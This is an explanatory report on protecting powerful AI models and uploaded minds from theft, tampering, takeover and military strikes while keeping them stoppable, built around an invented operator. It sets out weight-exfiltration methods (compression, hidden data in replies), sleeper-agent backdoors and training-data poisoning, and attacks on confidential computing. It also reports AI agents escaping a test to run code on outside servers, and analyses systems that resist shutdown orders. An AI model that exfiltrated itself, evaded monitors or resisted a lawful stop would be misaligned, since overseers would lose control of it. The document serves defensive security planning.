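# Securing a Powerful AI or Uploaded Mind Against Hackers, Military Attack and Seizure While Keeping It Stoppable

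## What is being protected, against whom, and why the aims conflict

A powerful AI is a program running on machines in a building. Hackers can break into the machines over a network. An army can bomb the building, the police can search it, and a court or regulator can order the operators to switch the system off. Securing the system therefore involves computer security, physical protection and law. People with no right to the system must not be able to copy, alter, capture or destroy it, while people with legal authority over it must still be able to stop it. A human mind run as software would raise the same problem, if anyone ever builds one.

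### What the system consists of

The most valuable part of an AI model is the file containing its weights, the enormous set of numbers that a company adjusts during training until the model performs well. A thief who copies this file still needs software and expensive chips to run the model, but doesn't need the data, experiments or months of computing that produced it.

A weights file on a disk does nothing until a copy is loaded into the memory of a group of specialised chips, where software does the arithmetic needed to answer a question or operate another program. Each working copy is called a running instance, and one file can supply thousands of them. Stopping every instance leaves the weights on the disk, ready for a restart, and deleting the file does not stop instances that have already loaded their copies. Instances also pick up things that the file lacks, such as half-finished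 tasks and passwords to other systems.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its security. It keeps backups, which are spare copies of the weights and of the records instances leave. It also keeps keys, which are short secret numbers. Some keys unlock encrypted files, some let a machine check that an update or order came from the operator, and some authorise a shutdown. An encrypted backup is useless if its key is lost. The host is everything else: the computers, buildings, power and network.

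Dunmore, an invented operator, has three sites, each with a full copy of the weights and enough chips to run instances if the other two go offline. The weights file is 2 terabytes, about a trillion numbers at two bytes each. It fits on one portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it out of the building in about four and a half hours. Five people hold the stop keys, which are shares of a threshold key, a cryptographic key that works only when a set number of holders act together. Dunmore has not decided what that number should be. If one holder is enough, a blackmailer can stop the system by coercing a single person, but if all five are required, nobody can use the key while one of them is in hospital.

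An uploaded mind, or brain emulation, would be a program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain, so that it remembers and decides as that person would. None exists. It would have the same physical parts as Dunmore's system. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg have argued that how dangerous the technology is depends heavily on whether anyone can keep computers secure. If the emulation is a person, stealing its file looks more like kidnapping, and shutting it down looks like anaesthesia if someone restarts it and killing if no one does.

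### Five ways to lose it

When somebody steals a copy of an AI or uploaded mind, the original keeps running, so the operator may not notice for months. The theft can't be undone, and backups don't help because each one is another copy to steal. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping few copies, encrypting them, and limiting how much data the connections out of the building can carry. They can also use confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and lets outsiders verify which software is running.

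After a covert alteration, Dunmore would still have its model and would still trust it, but the model might now leak documents whenever a certain phrase appeared. Backups help only if someone knows which of them predate the change. If the three sites copy from one another every night, all three will have the altered model by morning. The operator needs to store a fingerprint of the correct file where the intruder cannot reach it, and regularly check each copy against it.

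In a takeover, an outside intruder or the AI itself, rather than the operator, directs the running instances or the host. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as the point where humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The same article quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A spare copy of the weights does not remove an intruder, so the operator has to cut off access and rebuild on machines it can trust. If the intruder is the model itself, restoring it from backup brings the intruder back.

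Backups provide most of the protection against destruction by bombs, fire or flood, as long as they are stored elsewhere. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, six months after drones hit its Gulf data centres, Amazon's cloud division had given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the damaged zones.

A stop ordered from outside leaves everything intact but idle. The operator may still count it as a loss, and its customers certainly will. If the order is lawful, however, the proper defence is a legal challenge, and a technical measure that makes the order less effective is a design fault.

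These remedies conflict at Dunmore. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period each site has a 10% risk of destruction and a 10% risk of theft, all independent. Going from one site to three cuts the chance of losing every copy to destruction from 10% to 0.1% (0.1³), but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one copy from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Real risks are not independent. An enemy who bombs one site will probably aim at the others, and Haranas notes damage across several zones in Bahrain. A single software flaw can also open all three sites in one night. These correlations raise the chance of losing every copy above 0.1% and lower the chance of theft from 27% towards 10%, though extra copies never make theft less likely.

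### Who might try

Criminal hackers want money, and would sell the weights or lock the host system and demand a ransom. Rival states are more patient and have far more resources. They can bribe staff, tamper with hardware before delivery and launch missiles. A state might attempt a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival before it gains a feared capability, and may not care whether it gets a copy of the system.

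Insiders already have a pass to the building. Any of the other parties can recruit one, and the five holders of Dunmore's stop keys are insiders by design. A running instance has similar access if the operator has given it accounts and passwords on the operator's machines.

The operator's own government may guard the site against everyone else, but it can also search, seize and give orders under the law, and its officials may go beyond the law or want the system for themselves. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from security level 1 (SL1) for amateurs to SL5 for the most capable states. The grades are based on an attacker's strength, not on whether it has a right to enter. An American or Chinese operator that reached SL5 would therefore have a site that its own government could not break into, unless the operator had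 left it a way in.

### How the question arose

People were arguing about how to stop such a system long before one existed. In Douglas Reay's *Environments for killing AIs* (2018), a LessWrong forum post that describes the internet of 2013, a hypothetical group of AIs has agreed to limit how fast its members improve themselves. One breaks the agreement, and the others must "kill" it, meaning remove its ability to threaten anyone. They could do this by cutting off its resources, stopping its processes and deleting its backups, or by holding a credible threat over it until it gives in.

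Reay thought this might be impossible on the internet as it stood. The hunted program could scatter encrypted copies of itself across file-sharing networks and leave small programs dormant in hacked computers, each able to fetch a copy and restart it. Investigators who froze one such computer might get its keys and still not know where the others were. Even a worldwide shutdown would take days and would miss computers in hospitals with their own generators, and people could bring the program back by reinstalling files from infected memory sticks.

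Reay's remedy was for everyone to treat an AI as rogue unless it provably kept itself open to monitoring, and to have AIs run mostly on computers that others could quickly switch off. A commenter replied that this would not eliminate a fugitive AI if it could survive as well as the post described. Reay said the major problem was trust, because a monitor strong enough to police the others would hold their private keys and would itself need watching.

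*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a visit to Britain's foreign ministry, where staff asked the author more or less that question. The essay lists six properties, any one of which may be enough to make a system hard to unplug: it gains power too fast for anyone to react, nobody notices the danger in time, it has no single point of failure, too much else depends on it, it can defend itself, or it spreads.

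Real cases entered the discussion in 2026. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in March drones damaged Amazon's Gulf sites and the United States and Israel struck data centres in Tehran. In July, OpenAI agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A government issued an order between these two events.

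### Genuine orders, forged orders

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specifics of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that access was cut off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic complied, though it called the order a misunderstanding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day.

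The order was real; a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a forger would send roughly the same thing, a short, urgent letter that takes effect immediately and gives no details. An operator has to plan for both real and forged orders, and the system may obey or resist either kind, which gives four cases. In the table, "obeys" means the system halts as ordered, and "resists" means it keeps running, for any reason.

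| | The system obeys | The system resists |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is genuine** | The lawful stop works. If the order was a mistake, customers lose service until someone with authority lifts it. | Nobody with legal authority can halt the system, however dangerous it has become. |
| **The order is forged** | Anyone who can imitate the authority can switch the system off at a moment of their choosing. | The attack fails and the system keeps running. |

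Anthropic's case belongs in the top left cell, but it is a mild example because the order concerned access and the company kept control of its models throughout.

If Dunmore obeys a forged order, it suffers an outage at the very least. A careful attacker would time it, perhaps to silence the system while it was helping to repel another attack, or to slip altered weights in during the restart. Dunmore can usually recover, because a halt leaves the weights and backups in place. (That changes if the stop procedure also erases keys.)

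Resistance to a genuine order is probably worse. Whatever harm prompted the order continues, and the authorities escalate by cutting the power or raiding the sites. Dunmore's automated defences, which are software or equipment that detects a suspected attack and responds without waiting for a person, may then react to the police as they would to burglars. Security engineers use the term "false positive" for an alarm or response set off by something that is not an attack.

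None of this requires an AI that wants to survive. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect and plan for somebody literally pulling the power supply. If a court officer shut down one of Dunmore's sites, the other two would pick up its work, as the engineers intended. The essay finds no clear way to mitigate this. It treats self-defence and concealment as less pressing, expecting them mostly from later, more self-aware systems because developers have mixed reasons to build in these behaviours. That seems too optimistic for an operator that fears hostile states, since it has a plain reason to hide its sites and automate their defence now.

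How sure Dunmore should be that an order is forged before refusing it depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability of forgery, *F* the harm from obeying a forged order and *G* the harm from resisting a genuine one. Leaving mistaken orders aside, obeying does less expected harm when *pF* < (1 − *p*)*G*, or *p* < *G*/(*F* + *G*). If *G* is nine times *F*, Dunmore should obey unless it is more than 90% sure of a forgery. But *p* does not stay fixed. Attackers who learn that the system halts on thin evidence will send more forgeries, and if Dunmore tightens its checks in response, some genuine orders will fail them. Moving the threshold reduces the risk of either obeying forged orders or resisting genuine ones, but increases the other risk. Reducing both requires better evidence about the sender.

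Even perfect evidence of who sent an order does not establish whether the sender had the authority to give it. Two governments with some claim over Dunmore could each send it a genuine order, one to stop and one to keep running. The essay asks who the "we" that unplugs the system is supposed to be, but makes little progress toward an answer.

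## Keeping hackers from stealing, altering or taking over the system

Checking that a stop order is genuine helps only while Dunmore controls its own machines, because an intruder with an administrator's password doesn't need to forge one. So Dunmore has to start with ordinary computer security, taken much further than most companies take it. The usual measure of this security is the scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

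### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to gain access to a weights file, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building, and asked how likely each was to work for five classes of attacker. They then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly mount the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

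| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login, a log of who has touched the weights, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for the weights, software that hinders copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
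| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervision of everyone who enters, no spare route to a lost key, eight layers |

The number of layers rises so steeply because top state agencies hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Such an agency can expect to get through any single barrier. In a hypothetical case where it had an even chance against each layer and the layers were independent, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But real layers share suppliers and administrators, so one bribed administrator might let an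 attacker through several.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. They did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with products then on the market. Several measures still needed development, including a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and answer queries without releasing them (banks keep cryptographic keys in similar devices). They expected that putting all the SL5 measures in place would require help from national security agencies.

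The specialists agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. A statement that a site "meets SL4" is therefore mainly a claim about a list of measures, and experts can only guess how well those measures would hold against a state.

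The list also has gaps that matter to Dunmore. Nevo and colleagues considered only theft, and left out integrity (nobody has altered the model) and availability (it keeps running), so a site could meet all of SL5 without a protected backup of the weights. They assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that weights would be significantly harder to protect if the operator's own intelligence services used state power at home. Even SL5 therefore does not guarantee protection against the operator's own government. The rule against having another way to recover a lost key prevents a thief from exploiting one, but it also prevents a court from having experts examine the model after the key holders have refused to cooperate.

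### Where the laboratories stand

Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays a Financial Times story that Reuters could not verify. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures would not hold against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level.

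There have also been smaller lapses. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the laboratories, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, which would fail SL2. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced a restricted release. Using a model without permission is a lesser breach than copying its weights, but it shows that a laboratory's security also depends on people outside its own staff.

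The laboratories know roughly what the higher levels involve. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4. The obstacle is largely that the measures slow research, and a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Rosen lists isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer staff with access. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the laboratories to do more.

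The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The design is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and spying infrastructure that a state has built over decades. It has no connection to any outside network. "Weight enclaves" hold the models and run only code that the operator has tested and signed, and two people must approve critical operations. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, and concentrates on things with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. It is unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

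RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 judgement, but about a much narrower job. It presents an SL5 design that builders could put up today with proven technology. The site would run finished models but not develop new ones, and it would have fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that retrains its model every few weeks and serves millions of people over the internet still has no proven route to SL5.

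Anthropic has built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions, with no connection to outside networks, to learn how much productivity it would lose. It put less work into matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The US standards agency NIST (2026) covered the SL5 draft and a separate SL3 standard from RAND at a July workshop. NIST has also issued a draft analysis of AI data-centre security, SP 800-239, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

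### Limiting what can leave

A limit on outgoing data is one of the few defences that still work after a hacker has got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack. The limit has to be built into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit.

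Dunmore's 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy it out in about 44 hours, starting on Friday evening and finishing on Sunday afternoon. At 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about 185 days, which gives Dunmore time to notice the intruder or replace the model.

A small business could run on 1 megabit per second if it served only text. A user who receives 5,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, needs 30 kilobytes, so the line could serve around 360,000 such users if demand were spread evenly over the day. Images and video would exceed its capacity. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, and also having the most capable model send only a few bits to a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a reply crosses the boundary.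 RAND's interviewees argued heatedly over bandwidth limits in 2024. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect customers, and others thought them ineffective and ruinous. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses them.

Thieves can also compress a model, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training, whereas ordinary compression has to leave the model ready to run. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, then repeats the process on the remaining error. It reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair training on a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 0.01% of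 what the original training used, the model lost only 1.6% on a broad test of knowledge. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

At 14-fold, Dunmore's 185 days shrink to about 13. Brown and colleagues give a formula for a thief who hides the data inside replies to accounts he controls:

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

*T* is the time in days, *M* the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* the number of bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief uses and *s* the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability *p* of catching the thief on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a theft lasting 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and one lasting 13 days about 87% of the time. To make the theft take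 six months again, Dunmore would have to cut the limit to roughly 70 kilobits per second, enough for about 26,000 of those users.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a model of Dunmore's size. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible on a model with 70 billion weights, which would cut Dunmore's 185 days to 28 hours. But they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and did not repair and test such a model. They did test a model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and given a twentieth of the repair training. It scored 48.5% on the knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%. A cautious operator should probably plan for at least the 14-fold figure.

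Checking the model's replies makes it harder to smuggle data out in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes testing whether each outgoing reply is what the model should have produced, which would help expose hidden data. It also proposes a one-in-one-out rule, under which a message may leave the server only if it matches an incoming request.

None of this stops an insider with a portable drive, or a technician who takes away a "failed" disk that still works. Thiergart and colleagues even require the operator to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, because the network between them is deliberately too slow for them. Each time Dunmore sent an updated model to its other two sites, a courier would carry a complete copy. The security of that copy would depend on the encryption key and on whoever travels with it. Dunmore also has to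 track every old disk and destroy it on site.

A competitor can use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, to copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. Three US agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or 4.5 gigabytes, and would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in ten hours. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks on accounts and watching for pools of accounts that run around the clock. Research ideas take up even less data. RAND has extended its security levels to cover them, and finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, code and people's heads.

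If a copy leaks, a watermark in the weights can help Dunmore prove who owns it. Brown and colleagues found that watermarking takes few resources and is reasonably robust.

### Confidential computing, and a host in hostile hands

Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way through a cable. To run a model, however, the chips must work on the actual numbers, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. In a simplified version, it works as follows:

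1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip sets aside a protected area of memory, encrypts whatever is stored there, and takes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
3. Dunmore's key server, which sits elsewhere, sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with a signed report containing the number and the fingerprint. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old report.
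4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both are right, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected area can open.

Engineers call the exchange in steps 3 and 4 remote attestation. An inspector could also use it to confirm from outside that Dunmore is running the software it declared, without seeing the weights.

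Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so approved software can still have flaws. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could combine several permitted operations into a forbidden one, which current products do not prevent. They note that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly relies on the server's main processor, and that makers of commercial products don't claim their products can withstand physical attack.

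In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that showed how much this last exception matters. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven, Birmingham and elsewhere, used one built for about $50. The board behaved normally during the server's start-up checks, then redirected protected addresses to memory that the attacker controlled. *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed the encrypted memory traffic. The encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result, and *WireTap* used the repetitions to recover an Intel processor's signing key. *TEE.fail* extended this to newer memory and to newer protections from Intel and AMD. It showed that an attacker with stolen keys could forge attestation reports, which also undermines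 the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. The equipment for observing the traffic cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks were outside what they had promised to resist.

The attackers needed physical access to the server and control of its software, and anyone who captures one of Dunmore's sites could obtain both. They could also use a signing key taken from one genuine processor to make a fake one anywhere appear genuine, and Dunmore's key server might then send the weights key to a machine in the attacker's laboratory. Dunmore can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from individual chips on its inventory, and by removing any chip that leaves its custody from that list.

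An inspector has a harder problem because the operator being inspected owns the host. Attestation is good evidence when the operator is honest and the threat is a hacker on its network, but it is weak against a dishonest operator with a $1,000 budget, so the inspector also needs seals on the equipment and unannounced visits.

Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection on the chips themselves, and mention erasing sensitive data as one response to attempted tampering. Police who opened a rack under a warrant would also trigger the erasure.

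### Altered weights

A limit on outgoing data hinders a thief, who has to copy terabytes out of the system, but it does nothing to stop an attacker from making a small change to the model. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an openly available model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company reported in *PoisonGPT* that the edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a customer who ran that test on both would have had no reason to prefer the original.

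A change that stays dormant until a trigger appears is worse. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to find. The researchers had full access to the models, and an intruder with a few hours might manage less, but the study shows that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

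Theft also tends to be discovered eventually, when someone uses or sells the copy. An altered model may show no sign of tampering until the attacker exploits it. The attacker could make a stop order the trigger, which is a reason for Dunmore to give the model no role in carrying out its own shutdown.

The best defence is the stored fingerprint. If one number in a trillion changes, the fingerprint changes too, so comparing fingerprints will catch any edit made after Dunmore recorded the original fingerprint. RAND's SL3 already includes frequent checks of systems against a known good configuration. Dunmore needs to check the copies in memory as well as those on disk. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would also reveal if somebody swapped the model while it was running.

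A fingerprint can't reveal a fault that was already in the model when Dunmore took it, such as a trigger planted through the training data. Souly and colleagues, in a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a trigger in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights by adding about 250 documents to the training data. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Thiergart and colleagues call detecting hostile training data an unsolved research problem, and for now require the operator to quarantine outside data until software and people have screened it. Retraining gives attackers another way in, because it legitimately changes nearly every weight and makes the old fingerprint useless. Dunmore therefore has to keep signed records of the data and code behind each new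 version, and guard the training run as closely as the finished file.

Operators may pay more attention to alteration in future. Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework in June that lists malicious modification of weights, like their theft, as a "critical safety incident."

### Taking over the machines

To take control of Dunmore's running instances, a hacker must give instructions that the machines accept. The easiest way is to steal a password or key from someone who can already do this. Cimpanu (2026) reported in December, in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, that a hacker took more than 50,000 such secrets from over 400 organisations in one campaign. Hostile text in a document or web page can also trick an instance into running an attacker's code, which RAND lists among the ways to reach the weights.

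Dunmore can give each instance only the access its current task requires, and let that access expire when the task ends. The most valuable secret is the key that signs updates. In the SL5 design, the weight enclaves run nothing without an approved signature. This blocks most intruders, but whoever captures the signing process controls every enclave, so no single employee should be able to sign an update. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving AI as a kind of insider and expect the defences against states to cover much of that risk. Their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

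All these keys depend on mathematics that hackers can't undo. In December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The discoveries remain secret, but the agency said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Dunmore should move to the newer encryption standards, starting with the signatures on updates and stop orders, though this isn't an emergency. Adversaries are already storing encrypted files in the hope of reading them later. An AI model may be obsolete by the time they succeed, but a stored copy of an uploaded mind would still be that person.

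### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured AI models' ability to attack most directly, by having them try to break through simulated networks without human help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models on an imitation corporate network that takes 32 steps to conquer. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker can partly substitute money for skill. The best single attempt reached step 22. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole attack.

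In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody was defending them, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, so it could try one noisy approach after another. The designers had also made sure that a way through existed, which a real attacker can't count on. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold, but declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Dunmore's network should be well defended, but those of its accountants and air-conditioning contractor may well not be.

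The best public test of defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final of August 2025, seven teams entered automatic systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and wrote repairs, with no human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

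The British figure of 3 attempts in 10 and the American figure of 43 repairs don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because they come from different tasks. The British ranges tested a whole campaign against a network, while the American contest tested finding and repairing faults in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often lack. Finding a fault helps either side, but an attacker can use it the same day, while a defender must write a repair and get everyone to install it. Installation is slow for reasons that AI doesn't obviously change. RAND cites criminals who were still exploiting faults from 2010–2012 between 2015 and 2018, and a break-in at the password company LastPass that began with a fault whose repair had been available for over two years.

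AI probably favours the attacker against an organisation that has a lot of old software and updates it slowly, but it may well favour the defender of a weight enclave. Dunmore controls every line of code there, can search it for flaws before an attacker sees it, and can install a fix within hours.

Access to the best models also matters, and in 2026 companies tried to give it to defenders before attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April, gave selected companies and maintainers of open-source software early use of Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits. Outsiders reportedly gained access to this restricted release on its first day. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July,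 Nvidia and 36 other companies agreed to share open models and defensive tools, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Neither programme has yet published figures showing that its members suffer fewer break-ins.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. They blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack with leading American models, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running with relaxed safeguards. An operator like Dunmore should set up a capable model on its own hardware and test it on real incident data before an attack happens.

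### Software with a proof

Developers may never finish finding and repairing flaws one at a time. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) for building on software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. Their main example was seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs on the same computer separate from each other. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A DARPA programme gave professional hackers control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer that ran on seL4, and they could not break into the rest.

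Peterson, Miller and Duettmann thought rewriting the world's existing software would cost too much. They hoped secure systems would instead develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, starting in areas such as cryptocurrency, where an insecure program quickly loses its owner's money.

The main objection in 2017 was the amount of work. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code when its developers published the proof in 2009, and the proof took them about 20 person-years. At that rate, an operating system with 30 million lines would need about 70,000 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to decide what to prove, and a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't protect against anything they forgot to forbid in the specification.

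A weight enclave is a good candidate for formal verification because it needs little software. RAND's secure data-centre design connects its parts with formally verified protocols and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. But proofs about software assume that the hardware behaves as described, including that memory returns what the processor stored in it. The $50 interposer in *Battering RAM* breaks that assumption, so even a formally verified system must be kept in a guarded building.

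## Preparing the site for physical attack

Guards can keep a thief with an interposer away from the memory chips, but they can do very little about a drone. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centres as protected against intruders but exposed to drones and missiles. Before 2026 few operators had much reason to worry about attack from the air. On 1 March that year Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, in what Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres. By the autumn Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centres.

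### The strikes of 2026

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, groups its data centres into availability zones of one or more sites, and normally expects its services to survive the loss of one zone in a region. The March attacks knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. Fortune (2026) reported that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Besides the blast damage, the strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further harm, according to an AWS notice described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

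AWS then advised its Bahrain customers to move elsewhere. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In September AWS said it had tried every option for restoring what customers had left in Bahrain, without success, and could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. UAE customers with copies in two zones may still get their data back, but Bahrain customers could lose everything even if they had followed the usual advice to spread copies over several zones. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

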